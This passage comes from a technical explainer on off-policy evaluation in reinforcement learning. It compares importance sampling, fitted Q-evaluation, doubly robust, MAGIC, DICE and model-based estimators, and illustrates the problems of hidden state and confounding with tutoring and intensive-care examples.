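The average score, 0.55, estimates the value of the tutor's old policy.

### Importance sampling and its variants

Importance sampling multiplies each person's outcome $G_i$ by the importance weight $w_i$ and averages over the $n$ people:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

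The estimate from the four students is (2.304 + 1.792 + 0.256 + 0.032) / 4 = 1.096, which is higher than any score in the log and impossible if the maximum mark is 1. The weights should average about 1, but here they average 1.48 because two of the four students drew the sequence (1, 1), which the tutor's coin tosses would produce for one student in four on average.

The method is nevertheless right on average. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is the policy's probabilities for the actions multiplied by the person's probabilities for the responses. The responses have the same probabilities under either policy, so they cancel in the ratio and only the action probabilities remain:

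$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[w\,G] = \sum_{\tau} P_{\beta}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\beta}(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = V^{\pi}$$

An evaluator therefore doesn't need a theory of how students learn, and the observations don't have to be Markov. The method still requires coverage, correct behaviour probabilities and unconfounded records.

An estimator that is right on average may still be of little use. For a deterministic target policy in the probability tutor, importance sampling would return exactly 0 in about 98% of logs, because no student would have followed the full sequence. In the rare log where one student did, it would return about 45 times that student's gain.

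Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The example gives 4.384 / 5.92 = 0.741. A weighted average can't leave the range of observed scores, so the impossible result disappears. Normalising the weights introduces some bias, which shrinks as the log grows. With a single student, the weight cancels and the estimate is that student's score, which estimates the old policy's value. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how normalised estimates shift from the old policy's value towards the new one's as trajectories accumulate. In small logs they therefore tend to understate the difference between the two policies.

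The estimate from a particular log can still err in the other direction. In this log, students A and B carry 86% of the total weight, although the target policy would produce their sequence only 64% of the time. The policy would produce the sequence (0, 1) 16% of the time, but no student in the log received that sequence. The effective sample size is 5.92² / 13.54, or about 2.6 students.

Estimating the tutor's probabilities from the log, as Hanna and colleagues did, corrects part of this. Three of the four students received action 1 first, and two of those three received it again, so the estimated probability of (1, 1) is 0.5 instead of 0.25. The weights become 1.28, 1.28, 0.64 and 0.16, and the weighted estimate falls to 0.695. The weights average 0.84 rather than 1 because the target policy gives the missing sequence a probability of 0.16.

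Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a decision can't affect a reward that came before it. Each reward therefore needs only the weight accumulated up to its own step:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})}{\beta(a_{i,k}\mid h_{i,k})}$$

If student A had earned 0.5 after the first decision and 0.4 after the second, A's contribution would drop from 2.304 to 1.6 × 0.5 + 2.56 × 0.4 = 1.824. Early rewards avoid most of the growth in the weights. When the only reward is a final score, there are no earlier rewards to weight separately, so the method is identical to plain importance sampling.

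The per-decision version also has a weighted form, which divides by the sum of $\rho_{i,t}$ at each step. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) found it the best of the four reweighting methods tested. It needs trajectories of equal length, so shorter ones must be padded with empty steps. Estimators of this kind gave no meaningful result on Gao and colleagues' hospital-stay data.

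### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates the function $Q(h, a)$, the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $h$ and following the target policy from then on. The evaluator starts from $\hat Q_0 = 0$ and repeats one regression. In round $k$, every recorded step gets a target,

$$y_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h_{i,t+1})\,\hat Q_{k-1}(h_{i,t+1}, a)$$

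and a regression model, which may be a table, a linear equation or a neural network, learns to predict $y$ from the situation and the recorded action. After the last recorded step, the sum is zero. Each round carries information about outcomes one step further back, so a problem with $T$ steps needs $T$ rounds. The estimate is the average of $\sum_a \pi(a\mid h_1)\hat Q(h_1,a)$ over the people's starting situations.

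Applied to the four students, the first round predicts the final score from both actions. The averages are 0.8 for (1, 1), 0.4 for (1, 0) and 0.2 for (0, 0). Nobody received (0, 1). A linear equation fits the three averages exactly, as 0.2 + 0.2 × first action + 0.4 × second action, and it predicts 0.6 for the missing case. The second round works out the value of each first action:

- after action 1, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72
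- after action 0, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

The estimate is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.68. It assumes that the effects of the two actions add up, which can't be tested with this log. Without this assumption, if the true average score for (0, 1) could be anything from 0 to 1, the policy's value could be anywhere between 0.584 and 0.744 given the three observed averages.

The same calculation goes wrong when the recorded situation is incomplete. Suppose the log recorded which problem the student was on, but the regression had no access to the earlier action. The averages at the second step are then 0.8 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 0, and the estimate becomes 0.70. The regression counts some of the first action's benefit as an effect of the second, and this error can't be detected from the output.

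FQE's advantage is that the log doesn't have to contain the full sequence of actions, only each action in each kind of situation. Voloshin and colleagues found it the most accurate direct method when data were limited. FQE also assumes that the recorded situation contains everything relevant to the future and that the regression model can represent the true values. When the target policy prefers actions the log rarely contains, the regression extrapolates, and each later round uses the extrapolated values.

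### Simulation from a fitted model

An evaluator can instead fit a simulator. This means estimating from the log the probability $\hat P(o' \mid o, a)$ of each next observation and a reward function $\hat r(o, a)$, then drawing starting situations from the log, letting the target policy choose actions inside the simulator and averaging the simulated totals:

$$\hat V_{\text{MB}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r(\hat o_{j,t}, \hat a_{j,t}), \qquad \hat a_{j,t}\sim\pi,\quad \hat o_{j,t+1}\sim\hat P$$

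Simulating a person takes very little compute, so the evaluator can easily reduce the randomness of simulation by increasing $m$, the number of simulated people. This does not reduce the error in $\hat P$.

Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, built such a simulator for patients on mechanical ventilators, using records from 10,125 intensive-care stays with up to 18 four-hour decisions each. On held-out patients, its predictions of blood oxygen saturation four hours ahead were off by 1.08 percentage points on average. This is a good result for one step, but an evaluation chains up to 18 steps, each starting from the previous prediction. If the simulator overestimated saturation by only 0.1 points per step and nothing offset it, the error would reach 1.8 points after 18 steps.

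The one-step test also covers only actions that doctors took. Weng and colleagues warn that simulated values can be too high when the policy reaches combinations of states and actions that are rare in the training data. The simulator has little data to predict from in those cases, and a learned policy may reach them because an earlier model overestimated their value.

### Doubly robust estimators and MAGIC

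A doubly robust estimator starts with the model's estimate and uses reweighted data only to correct the model's errors. For a fitted $\hat Q$, let $\hat V(h) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\hat Q(h,a)$. The estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\hat V(h_{i,1}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{i,t}\left[r_{i,t} - \hat Q(h_{i,t},a_{i,t}) + \gamma\hat V(h_{i,t+1})\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the surprise at step $t$, meaning what happened minus what the model predicted.

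The crude model for the four students, which leaves out the earlier action, gave 0.70. Its prediction errors are all zero at the first step. At the second step they are +0.1 for student A, −0.1 for B, +0.1 for C and −0.1 for D. Multiplied by the weights, they add up to 0.048, and dividing by four gives a correction of 0.012, so the estimate is 0.712. The large weights now multiply errors of 0.1 instead of scores of up to 0.9, which keeps the result in a plausible range. With a model that predicted 0 for everybody, the formula would give 1.096 again.

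Thomas and Brunskill explain that the estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are known, even when the model is wrong, and tends to have low error if the model is accurate, even when the probabilities are wrong. With hospital records, the behaviour probabilities may be unknown and the model may be inaccurate. Voloshin and colleagues found that poor estimates of the behaviour policy made doubly robust methods less accurate than simple direct methods like FQE.

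Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) divides by the sum of the weights at each step, as weighted importance sampling does, and gives 0.708 in the example. They compared it with five reweighting estimators and a fitted simulator in three artificial problems, running 128 trials of each setting. WDR had the lowest error of all the estimators that use weights. It also did far better than the simulator in a two-step problem where three of the four states looked identical to the policy, which made the simulator wrong no matter how much data it had. The simulator did far better than WDR in a problem with 20 random steps, where the simulator had exactly the right form.

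WDR can be less accurate than a perfect model used alone, even though it includes that model. If outcomes are random, individual outcomes differ from a correct average prediction, and large weights amplify these differences, which are only noise.

MAGIC, also from Thomas and Brunskill, addresses this by blending. It computes a series of estimates $g^{(j)}$, each of which uses importance weights for the first $j$ steps and relies on the model for the rest. At one end is the pure model and at the other is WDR. MAGIC then takes a weighted average $\sum_j x_j g^{(j)}$, where the $x_j$ are non-negative, add up to 1, and minimise an estimate of the mean squared error:

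$$x^{\top}\left(\hat\Omega + \hat b\,\hat b^{\top}\right)x$$

$\hat\Omega$ holds the estimated variances and covariances of the $g^{(j)}$. The vector $\hat b$ holds their estimated biases, based on how far each one lies outside a confidence interval around the fully reweighted estimate. In a small log that interval is wide, so a biased model's estimate can fall inside it and be assigned zero bias. MAGIC then relies on the model when there is too little data to check it. MAGIC also requires choosing which values of $j$ to include.

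With real patients, the choice of estimator can matter as much as the choice of policy. Weng and colleagues wanted to know whether adding information from doctors' and nurses' notes, with the copied text removed, led to better ventilator policies than structured data alone. They tried two ways of removing repetition and evaluated the resulting policies with four estimators:

| Estimator | Gain, repetition removed after encoding the text | Gain, repeated sentences removed first |
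|---|---|---|
| FQE | +0.12 | +0.27 |
| Weighted doubly robust | +0.22 | +0.41 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.40 | +0.64 |
| Simulation from a fitted model | +0.73 | +0.75 |

All eight estimated gains were positive with intervals that excluded zero, and Weng and colleagues base their conclusion on this agreement. The size of the gain is much less certain, since the simulation estimate of the first gain is six times the FQE estimate. The four estimates are also not independent, because they use the same patients and the same reward, WDR includes the FQE model, and both weighted methods need an estimate of the probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices. An unrecorded influence on both treatment and outcome could bias all four in the same direction.

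### Estimating how often each situation arises

Importance weights grow with the horizon because they multiply ratios over the whole history. Another family of methods asks how often each situation would come up under the target policy compared with the log. The best-known members have names ending in DICE, for distribution correction estimation. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the discounted share of steps that people would spend in situation $s$ under the target policy, and $d^{\beta}(s)$ the share in the log. With the ratio $\omega(s) = d^{\pi}(s)/d^{\beta}(s)$, the value is

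$$V^{\pi} = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\right)\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\beta}}\left[\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)\right]$$

Each step has one action ratio, however long the trajectory. Many DICE methods estimate a single ratio for the situation and action together, so they don't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

To find $\omega$, the evaluator uses a bookkeeping condition. In a long-running process with discount factor $\gamma$ and starting distribution $\mu$, visits to any situation must come either from people who start there or from people who arrive from another situation:

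$$d^{\pi}(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The evaluator searches for the ratio that makes the reweighted log satisfy this condition as closely as possible.

In the probability tutor, evaluating a policy that gives its preferred option probability 0.8 leaves an effective sample of about one student over ten steps. If the two policies led students into the same mix of situations by the last problem, only the last action ratio would matter for a final score, and the effective sample would rise to 1,307 / 1.98, or about 660.

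That saving depends on a strong assumption. When the only outcome is a post-test, the situation recorded at the last step must summarise everything the earlier teaching did, and student logs may fall far short of this. In the four-student example, if the situation is just the problem number, both policies visit each situation equally often, so $\omega = 1$. The final scores then get the weights 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the estimate is 0.70, the same as from FQE without the earlier action, because both methods drop the lasting effect of the first decision. The ratio can also be hard to fit. The version that Voloshin and colleagues tested was highly competitive over long horizons in small problems, but did worse than other direct methods when the observations were images.

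### Why a learner's own value function is not an evaluation

Many learning algorithms produce a value estimate along with the policy, but that estimate can be too high. In Q-learning, the regression target is $r + \gamma\max_a \hat Q(h', a)$, which is like FQE's target except that it takes the highest estimate instead of averaging over a fixed policy's actions. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose three teaching options are equally good, with a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.585. With 25 options, the number of dose combinations used for sepsis, it averages 0.70. Q-learning takes this maximum at every step, so the excess carries back to the estimates for earlier decisions.

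Some algorithms, such as the conservative Q-learning (CQL) that Weng and colleagues used, guard against this by lowering the values of actions that the log doesn't support. This makes the policy more cautious, but the values are deliberately distorted, so they aren't estimates of the policy's value either.

Cautious learning also doesn't guarantee an accurate evaluation. In a Stanford course project on tutoring, Bora found that CQL shifted only about 11% of the probability between actions, yet the policy's estimated value rose by 60%. Making the policy more deterministic raised the estimate further, but a deterministic baseline that stayed close to the records showed no such inflation. Bora concluded that the rise was an evaluation error. The evaluator should at least fit a separate model for the finished policy, using people whose records weren't used to learn it.

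### Expected cumulative reward in tutoring research

Research on tutoring long had its own version of this problem. The researchers fitted a student model to a log, calculated the best policy for that model, and reported the reward that the model predicted for it, known as the expected cumulative reward (ECR):

$$\text{ECR} = \sum_{s}\hat\mu(s)\,\hat V^{*}(s)$$

$\hat\mu$ is the estimated distribution of starting states, and $\hat V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy inside the fitted model. Several teams fitted a separate model for each of many sets of student features and chose the policy with the highest ECR for their experiment.

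Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) showed in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations* that expected cumulative reward (ECR) is biased and need not approach a policy's true value even with unlimited data. A richer set of features splits the students into smaller groups, whose averages are noisier, and the policy computed from the model picks the option that looks best in each group. The more a model overfits, the more reward it tends to predict, so choosing models by ECR favours those that overfit.

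Errors in a model's form have a similar effect. A student model without forgetting, for example, treats ten repetitions of a word in one afternoon as equal to ten spread over a month. A policy that crams can look excellent under that model but lead to poor scores on a delayed test. Testing the policy in the same model can't expose the error, because that test also assumes no forgetting.

In at least three tutoring experiments, a single student model predicted that an adaptive policy would do better than the policy it was meant to replace, but real students did not learn significantly more from it.

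Mandel and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which doesn't depend on a student model and can compare policies built on different descriptions of the student. In an educational game, the policy they chose led players to complete more levels than a random order or one designed by experts. Their goal was to increase the number of levels completed, which is not the same as learning. Importance sampling works here only because such a comparison can be limited to a few decisions per student.

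### The Robust Evaluation Matrix

For longer sequences, *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes simulating each policy under several student models. The rows of the matrix are student models fitted to past data, the columns are candidate policies, and each cell is the average outcome when that policy teaches simulated students from that model. An evaluator prefers one policy to another only if it does better in every row, because a policy that does better only under the model it was derived from probably depends on a quirk of that model.

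They illustrated the method with two case studies. The first used a tutor that teaches fractions to fourth and fifth graders. The team collected data from more than 1,000 students who worked through activities in a partly random order, then tested five teaching policies on over 300 students. The model used to build the adaptive policies predicted that they would do better, but post-test scores showed no significant difference. The predicted advantage did not hold reliably under the other student models, so the team could have used the matrix to spot the problem before the experiment.

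The second case study used earlier experiments on concept learning, in which people work out a hidden rule from examples. Researchers had simulated teaching policies under three psychological models of how people form concepts, then tested the policies with real learners. The model-based policies generally taught faster than a random order of examples, although none was best on every task. In this case, the policies that did well in the matrix also helped real learners.

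Both case studies applied the method to experiments whose results were already known. The team then used it to choose a policy for a new experiment. The policy gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills they had probably mastered. The student models predicted an improvement of 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point post-test, and most predicted at least one point. The 220 students in the experiment averaged 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the baseline. Scores rose slightly more from pre-test to post-test under the new policy (1.55 against 1.32 points on average), but the difference wasn't significant.

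The researchers found two likely reasons. The new students differed from those in the old data, and every model took its time per problem from past records. Some problems had been quick in those records because students reached them late, after a lot of practice. The same problems took much longer when the new policy put them first. Testing under several models protects against errors that differ between the models, but not against an assumption they all share.

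The rows are also more useful separately than as an average. In *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, another Stanford course project, Argento and Wu trained policies on three kinds of reward and tested them on three simulated learners. Compared with a quiz-based reward, a reward learned from preferences led the policy to teach a wider range of concepts to two of the learners and a narrower range to the third, a difference that was hidden when the three were pooled. Varying a single simulator takes less work. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, based on a public dataset from tens of thousands of students, tests policies against simulated learners who are stronger or weaker than those in the data. It also found that a larger description of the student's state was not always better.

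### What the general benchmarks found

Researchers need problems with known answers to compare estimators, and they have mostly used games and simulated robots. Voloshin and colleagues ran 33 methods on eight environments, including an Atari driving game, a car that must climb a hill, and small artificial networks of states. They varied the horizon, the amount of data and the distance between the policies, and computed each true value from 10,000 runs of the target policy.

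They found no method that was best overall. MAGIC combined with FQE came within 10% of the best method for a condition more often than any other, but only in 30.0% of conditions. The rate was 23.7% for FQE alone and 4.7% for weighted per-decision importance sampling.

The results also contradicted the common beliefs that doubly robust methods are generally superior, that a long horizon is the main cause of failure, and that a fitted simulator is the natural direct method. Which method did best depended on several conditions at once. Randomness in the environment and large differences between the policies favoured direct methods, at least while data were scarce. Hidden information favoured combined methods, which did substantially better than direct ones when the researchers removed part of the state from an otherwise identical problem. Each estimator kept the same settings within an environment,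 so the rankings don't show how sensitive the methods are to those settings.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) added larger robot-control problems, known as DOPE, and tested how well estimators select policies as well as how accurate they are. Each problem comes with 10 to 96 candidate policies of known value. The paper scores estimates by their absolute error, by the correlation between their ranking of the policies and the true ranking, and by regret@k, which is the true value of the best policy overall minus that of the best policy among the $k$ with the highest estimates. An estimator that is 0.2 too high for every policy has a large error but zero regret@1, and one with small errors can still rank two close policies in the wrong order.

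Fu and colleagues tracked policies that offline algorithms had learned from the same records, and found that the policies' true values varied widely with the algorithm, its settings and when training stopped. The choice of policy therefore matters, and without live tests it has to be based on estimated values. The study's benchmark omits the behaviour probabilities, which are also missing from hospital records, so methods that need these probabilities must estimate them.

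Newer methods combine models and weights more closely. In *Abstract Reward Processes*, Chaudhari, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) group situations into a few categories, use importance weights to correct the counts of how people move between them, and calculate the policy's value from the resulting table. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, even though the grouping discards information about the state. In twelve test cases, including a simulator built from intensive-care data, the best version beat the existing methods every time, and the median version did so in seven. The median is the fairer figure for practitioners, who can't tell in advance which version will be best.

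*Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) combines the results of several estimators to minimise variance. On a public log of recommendations, this improved precision by over 50%, as much as collecting four times the data would. However, recommendations are single decisions, and combining estimators can't remove a bias they share.

The older findings still work as a starting point, but benchmark logs often contain more trajectories than a course or hospital ward can supply, and none of the benchmark problems involved real people.

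| Estimator | Horizon | Coverage | Data size | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | One to three decisions | Target close to the old policy, logged probabilities | Large | Wild or impossible values |
| Weighted and per-decision weighted | Short | Target close to the old policy | Moderate | A few people decide the result |
| FQE | Short to long | Each action common in each kind of situation | Small to moderate | Extrapolation, incomplete state |
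| Simulation from a fitted model | Short to long | Same as FQE | Small, if the model's form is right | Optimism that builds up over steps |
| Weighted doubly robust, MAGIC | Short to medium | Moderate distance from the old policy | Moderate to large | Bad model and bad probabilities together |
| DICE | Long | Every situation the target reaches is in the log | Large | Recorded state omits effects of earlier actions |

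## Deciding whether hidden state biases the estimate

Logs from tutors and hospital wards are almost always partially observable, because they don't record everything a student understands or exactly how ill a patient is. Whether this biases an estimate depends mostly on who chose the actions and what they knew. If software chose them using only information in the log, an evaluator can still reweight whole trajectories, however much is hidden. If a clinician or teacher relied on something that is missing from the log and also affected the outcome, every estimator described so far can be wrong. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) calls the first case an unconfounded POMDP and the second a confounded POMDP.

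The formal condition for the unconfounded case is *sequential ignorability*, which means that among people with the same recorded history, the action is independent of how each person would respond to any possible sequence of actions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that most OPE methods rely on this condition, often without stating it, and that observational records with an unknown behaviour policy almost always violate it.

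### Why reweighting survives hidden state

Some health apps run micro-randomised trials, in which the app decides at random, many times a day, whether to prompt the user to be active. The probability of a prompt can depend on what the app records, and can be zero while the user is driving, for instance. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) gives mood as an example of hidden state in these trials. Mood lasts from one hour to the next and changes how people respond, but the app doesn't measure it.

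Importance sampling works because the probabilities of people's responses cancel in the ratio. They also cancel when the trajectory $\tau$ includes hidden states. Its probability under the target policy is then

$$P_{\pi}(\tau) = \mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Omega(o_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. Under the app's old policy the formula is the same, with $\beta(a_t \mid h_t)$ in place of $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Dividing one by the other gives

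$$\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\beta}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

The evaluator doesn't know $\mu$, $\Omega$ or $P$, but they cancel because a user's mood responds to a prompt in the same way whichever rule sent it. The evaluator can compute the remaining action probabilities from the log.

Mandel and colleagues used data from Refraction, a game about fractions that chose the next concept at random from the permitted ones at six points. The first choice was reached by 11,300 players, whose understanding was hidden. The researchers reweighted these records to compare policies, then ran four policies live with 500 players each. All four average rewards fell inside the 95% intervals from the offline evaluation, and the best adaptive policy scored 32% higher than both the random order and the designers' order. The offline estimates varied a lot between time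 periods, so this agreement rules out only a large bias.

The cancellation does nothing about variance, so the effective sample size is as small as before.

### Why a value model can still go wrong

Randomisation doesn't protect FQE in the same way. Suppose a tutor gives each student two problems, and for each problem chooses at random whether to show a worked solution or let the student solve it alone. After the first problem, 80% of students who saw a worked solution have mastered the skill, compared with 20% of those who solved it alone. Nobody records mastery. If the tutor shows a worked solution to the second problem, the final score averages 0.6 whether or not the student has mastered the skill. If the student solves it alone, the score averages 0.9 with mastery and 0.3 without.

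An evaluator runs FQE using only the problem number as the situation:

| First choice, second choice | True average score | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution, alone | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Worked solution, worked solution | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alone, worked solution | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alone, alone | 0.42 | 0.60 |

In the log, half the students have mastered the skill by the second problem, so solving alone averages (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, the same as a worked solution. The regression then assigns 0.6 to both first choices, so the best and worst policies get the same estimate. This happens because the target policy changes the mix of hidden states behind the same observation, while the regression still averages over the mix in the log. Reweighting gets all four values right because about a quarter of the students received each sequence.

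*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) distinguishes hidden variables that are drawn independently at every step from those that persist. Economists often assume that shocks, such as an earthquake in an oil field, are independent across steps. In that case the recorded states still form a Markov process, and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) on randomised data is sound. Hidden variables in medicine, such as a patient's socio-economic status, are almost always persistent. Persistent variables bias many off-policy evaluation methods even on data from a randomised trial, though importance sampling is an exception.

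Adding the history to the regression removes this bias. In the example, adding the first action is enough. Students who had a worked solution and then solved alone average 0.78, and FQE recovers all four values. In general, treating the whole history $h_t$ as the state restores the Markov property. However, *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that the ratio of a history's probabilities under the two policies is the product of all the earlier action ratios, which is the importance weight. FQE then loses its advantage over reweighting, because almost every full history is unique.

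Analysts therefore compress the history into a summary. For a tutor's log, the summary might keep the previous action, the number of hints so far and a running error rate. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used a recurrent neural network, which updates its summary as it reads a patient's record hour by hour. They trained it on intensive-care stays to predict the next measurements and whether the patient would die within 30 days of discharge. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses an encoded history as the state for sepsis, with a training term that pushes the summary to correlate with three standard severity scores. HOPE instead handles hidden state using nearest neighbours in the log.

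An evaluator can check a summary of a person's history by adding older actions and measurements to the regression. If these improve predictions of later outcomes for held-out people, the summary omits relevant information. If they don't, the summary may be adequate, or the sample may be too small to tell.

Hu and Wager's method keeps the weights and shortens the history instead. It weights each reward by the current action and only the $k$ actions before it:

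$$\hat V_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t>k} w^{(k)}_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}}{n\,(T-k)}, \qquad w^{(k)}_{i,t} = \frac{\pi(a_{i,t-k}\mid o_{i,t-k})}{\beta(a_{i,t-k}\mid o_{i,t-k})}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\beta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}$$

Using a window of the last $k$ actions works if the effects of older actions fade, including their effects on hidden state. As the window gets longer, the bound on the bias shrinks exponentially and the bound on the variance grows exponentially, so an intermediate length is best. In a small simulation with one hidden yes-or-no variable and 300 time steps, the best $k$ rose from 3 to 5 as the number of people rose from 100 to 900. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes with hourly decisions and unrecorded meals, it rose from 8 to 11. An analyst can choose $k$ from the data by computing an interval for every window length and taking the shortest window whose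 interval shares a common value with the intervals of all longer windows.

The method estimates a long-run average of frequent rewards, so it suits an activity app but not a course with one post-test. The earliest lessons in such a course are meant to have lasting effects, and a short window would leave those lessons out.

Zhang and Jiang (2025) proved that no method can evaluate all history-dependent policies with a manageable amount of data if it uses the target policy only on histories that appear in the log. This limit applies to both importance sampling and FQE. Fitting a complete POMDP, including its hidden states, and simulating from it can avoid the limit, because the simulation also produces histories that never occurred. Their guarantee for this approach requires that the log cover the hidden states and that the observations reveal something about them. It also assumes that the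 true process is among the models considered, which is hard to defend for a student's mind.

### When someone acted on what the log lacks

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of an illness and half have a mild form, and the database doesn't record which. A drug helps both groups. Clinicians can tell which form a patient has, and they treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

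| | Survival, severe | Survival, mild | Average in the log | Average if everyone got this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.635 | 0.775 |
| No drug | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Nine in ten treated patients are severe, so their average survival is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635. Nine in ten untreated patients are mild, so their average is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.85. The drug appears to lower survival by 21.5 percentage points, but it actually raises it by 12.5. Under the clinicians' own choices, about 74% of patients survive. An evaluator comparing these averages would predict that withholding the drug from everyone would raise survival to 85%, but it would fall to 65%.

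None of the estimators removes the bias. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the usual remedy for an unknown behaviour policy, which is to estimate it from the data. Half the patients in this log received the drug, so the estimated probability of treatment is 0.5 and every treated patient gets a weight of 2. Importance sampling then gives an estimate of 0.635 for treating everyone. FQE gives the same estimate, and so does a doubly robust estimator, because the model's errors average zero. The usual diagnostics look good, with an average weight of 1 and an effective sample size of half the log. A larger log would narrow the interval but leave the bias unchanged.

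The correct denominators are 0.9 for a severe patient and 0.1 for a mild one. For a single decision, Bruns-Smith's expression for the bias amounts to multiplying each treated patient's outcome by the average probability of treatment over that patient's own probability:

$$0.9 \times 0.60 \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.1 \times 0.95 \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.30 + 0.475 = 0.775$$

But this requires knowing which patients were severely ill. Tennenholtz and colleagues make the same point for whole trajectories. When the behaviour policy depends on the hidden state $s_t$, so do the importance weights, through $\beta(a_t \mid s_t)$.

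If software had assigned the drug by coin toss, the treated and untreated groups would each have been half severe and half mild. The average outcomes in the log would be 0.775 for treated patients and 0.65 for untreated patients, even though severity would still be hidden.

Confounding doesn't always bias the estimate this much. Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated ten million four-step patient trajectories in which the doctor's mood and impression of the patient affected both treatment and outcome. They varied the strength of this influence from 0 to 1. In a typical environment, the error of importance sampling grew with the influence, and above about 0.3 the method wrongly ranked the target policy over the doctor's. They also searched for an environment where importance sampling stayed unbiased despite the confounding, and found one.

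A longer history helps only to the extent that the record reflects what the clinician saw. Romero-Hernández and Camara had 47,144 stays and used a recurrent summary, but they still judged their two sedation policies by how closely doctors' doses had agreed with them. Mortality was slightly higher when doses agreed more closely with the policy that minimised only pain (correlation 0.119), and lower when they agreed more closely with the policy that also counted deaths (−0.316). Doctors may have had uncharted reasons for their doses, which could produce such correlations even if the doses did not affect mortality.

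### Questions to ask about a dataset

An evaluator can't tell from the log alone which case applies, because a harmful drug that doctors gave out at random would also produce the figures 0.635 and 0.85. The evaluator has to find out how the actions were chosen, usually by asking the people who built the system or worked on the ward.

The most useful question is whether someone can list every input to each decision, and whether all of those inputs are in the log. The answer is yes for a tutor that drew its actions at random from probabilities it stored. It isn't always yes for software, because, as Namkoong and colleagues note, automated systems at technology companies also depend on features that nobody logs. It is rarely yes for clinicians, who look at patients and talk to them but record little of what they learn in a coded form. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital.

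An input to the decision that is missing from the log can bias the estimate only if it is connected to the outcome other than through the action. For example, a doctor may have picked one of two drugs because the other was out of stock that morning. Leaving the shortage out of the log causes no bias as long as it has no other connection with how patients fare.

The evaluator also needs to know whether the recorded action is the one that happened. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) studies sepsis records in which the recorded and actual actions may differ, and warns that standard OPE then evaluates the wrong thing. Overrides are a common reason for the difference. Suppose that software in the hospital example recommends the drug by coin toss, and clinicians override half of the "no drug" recommendations for severe patients, which is one in eight of all recommendations. If the log contains only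 what patients received, survival is 0.74 with the drug and 0.733 without, a difference of 0.7 points, although the drug's real benefit is 12.5 points.

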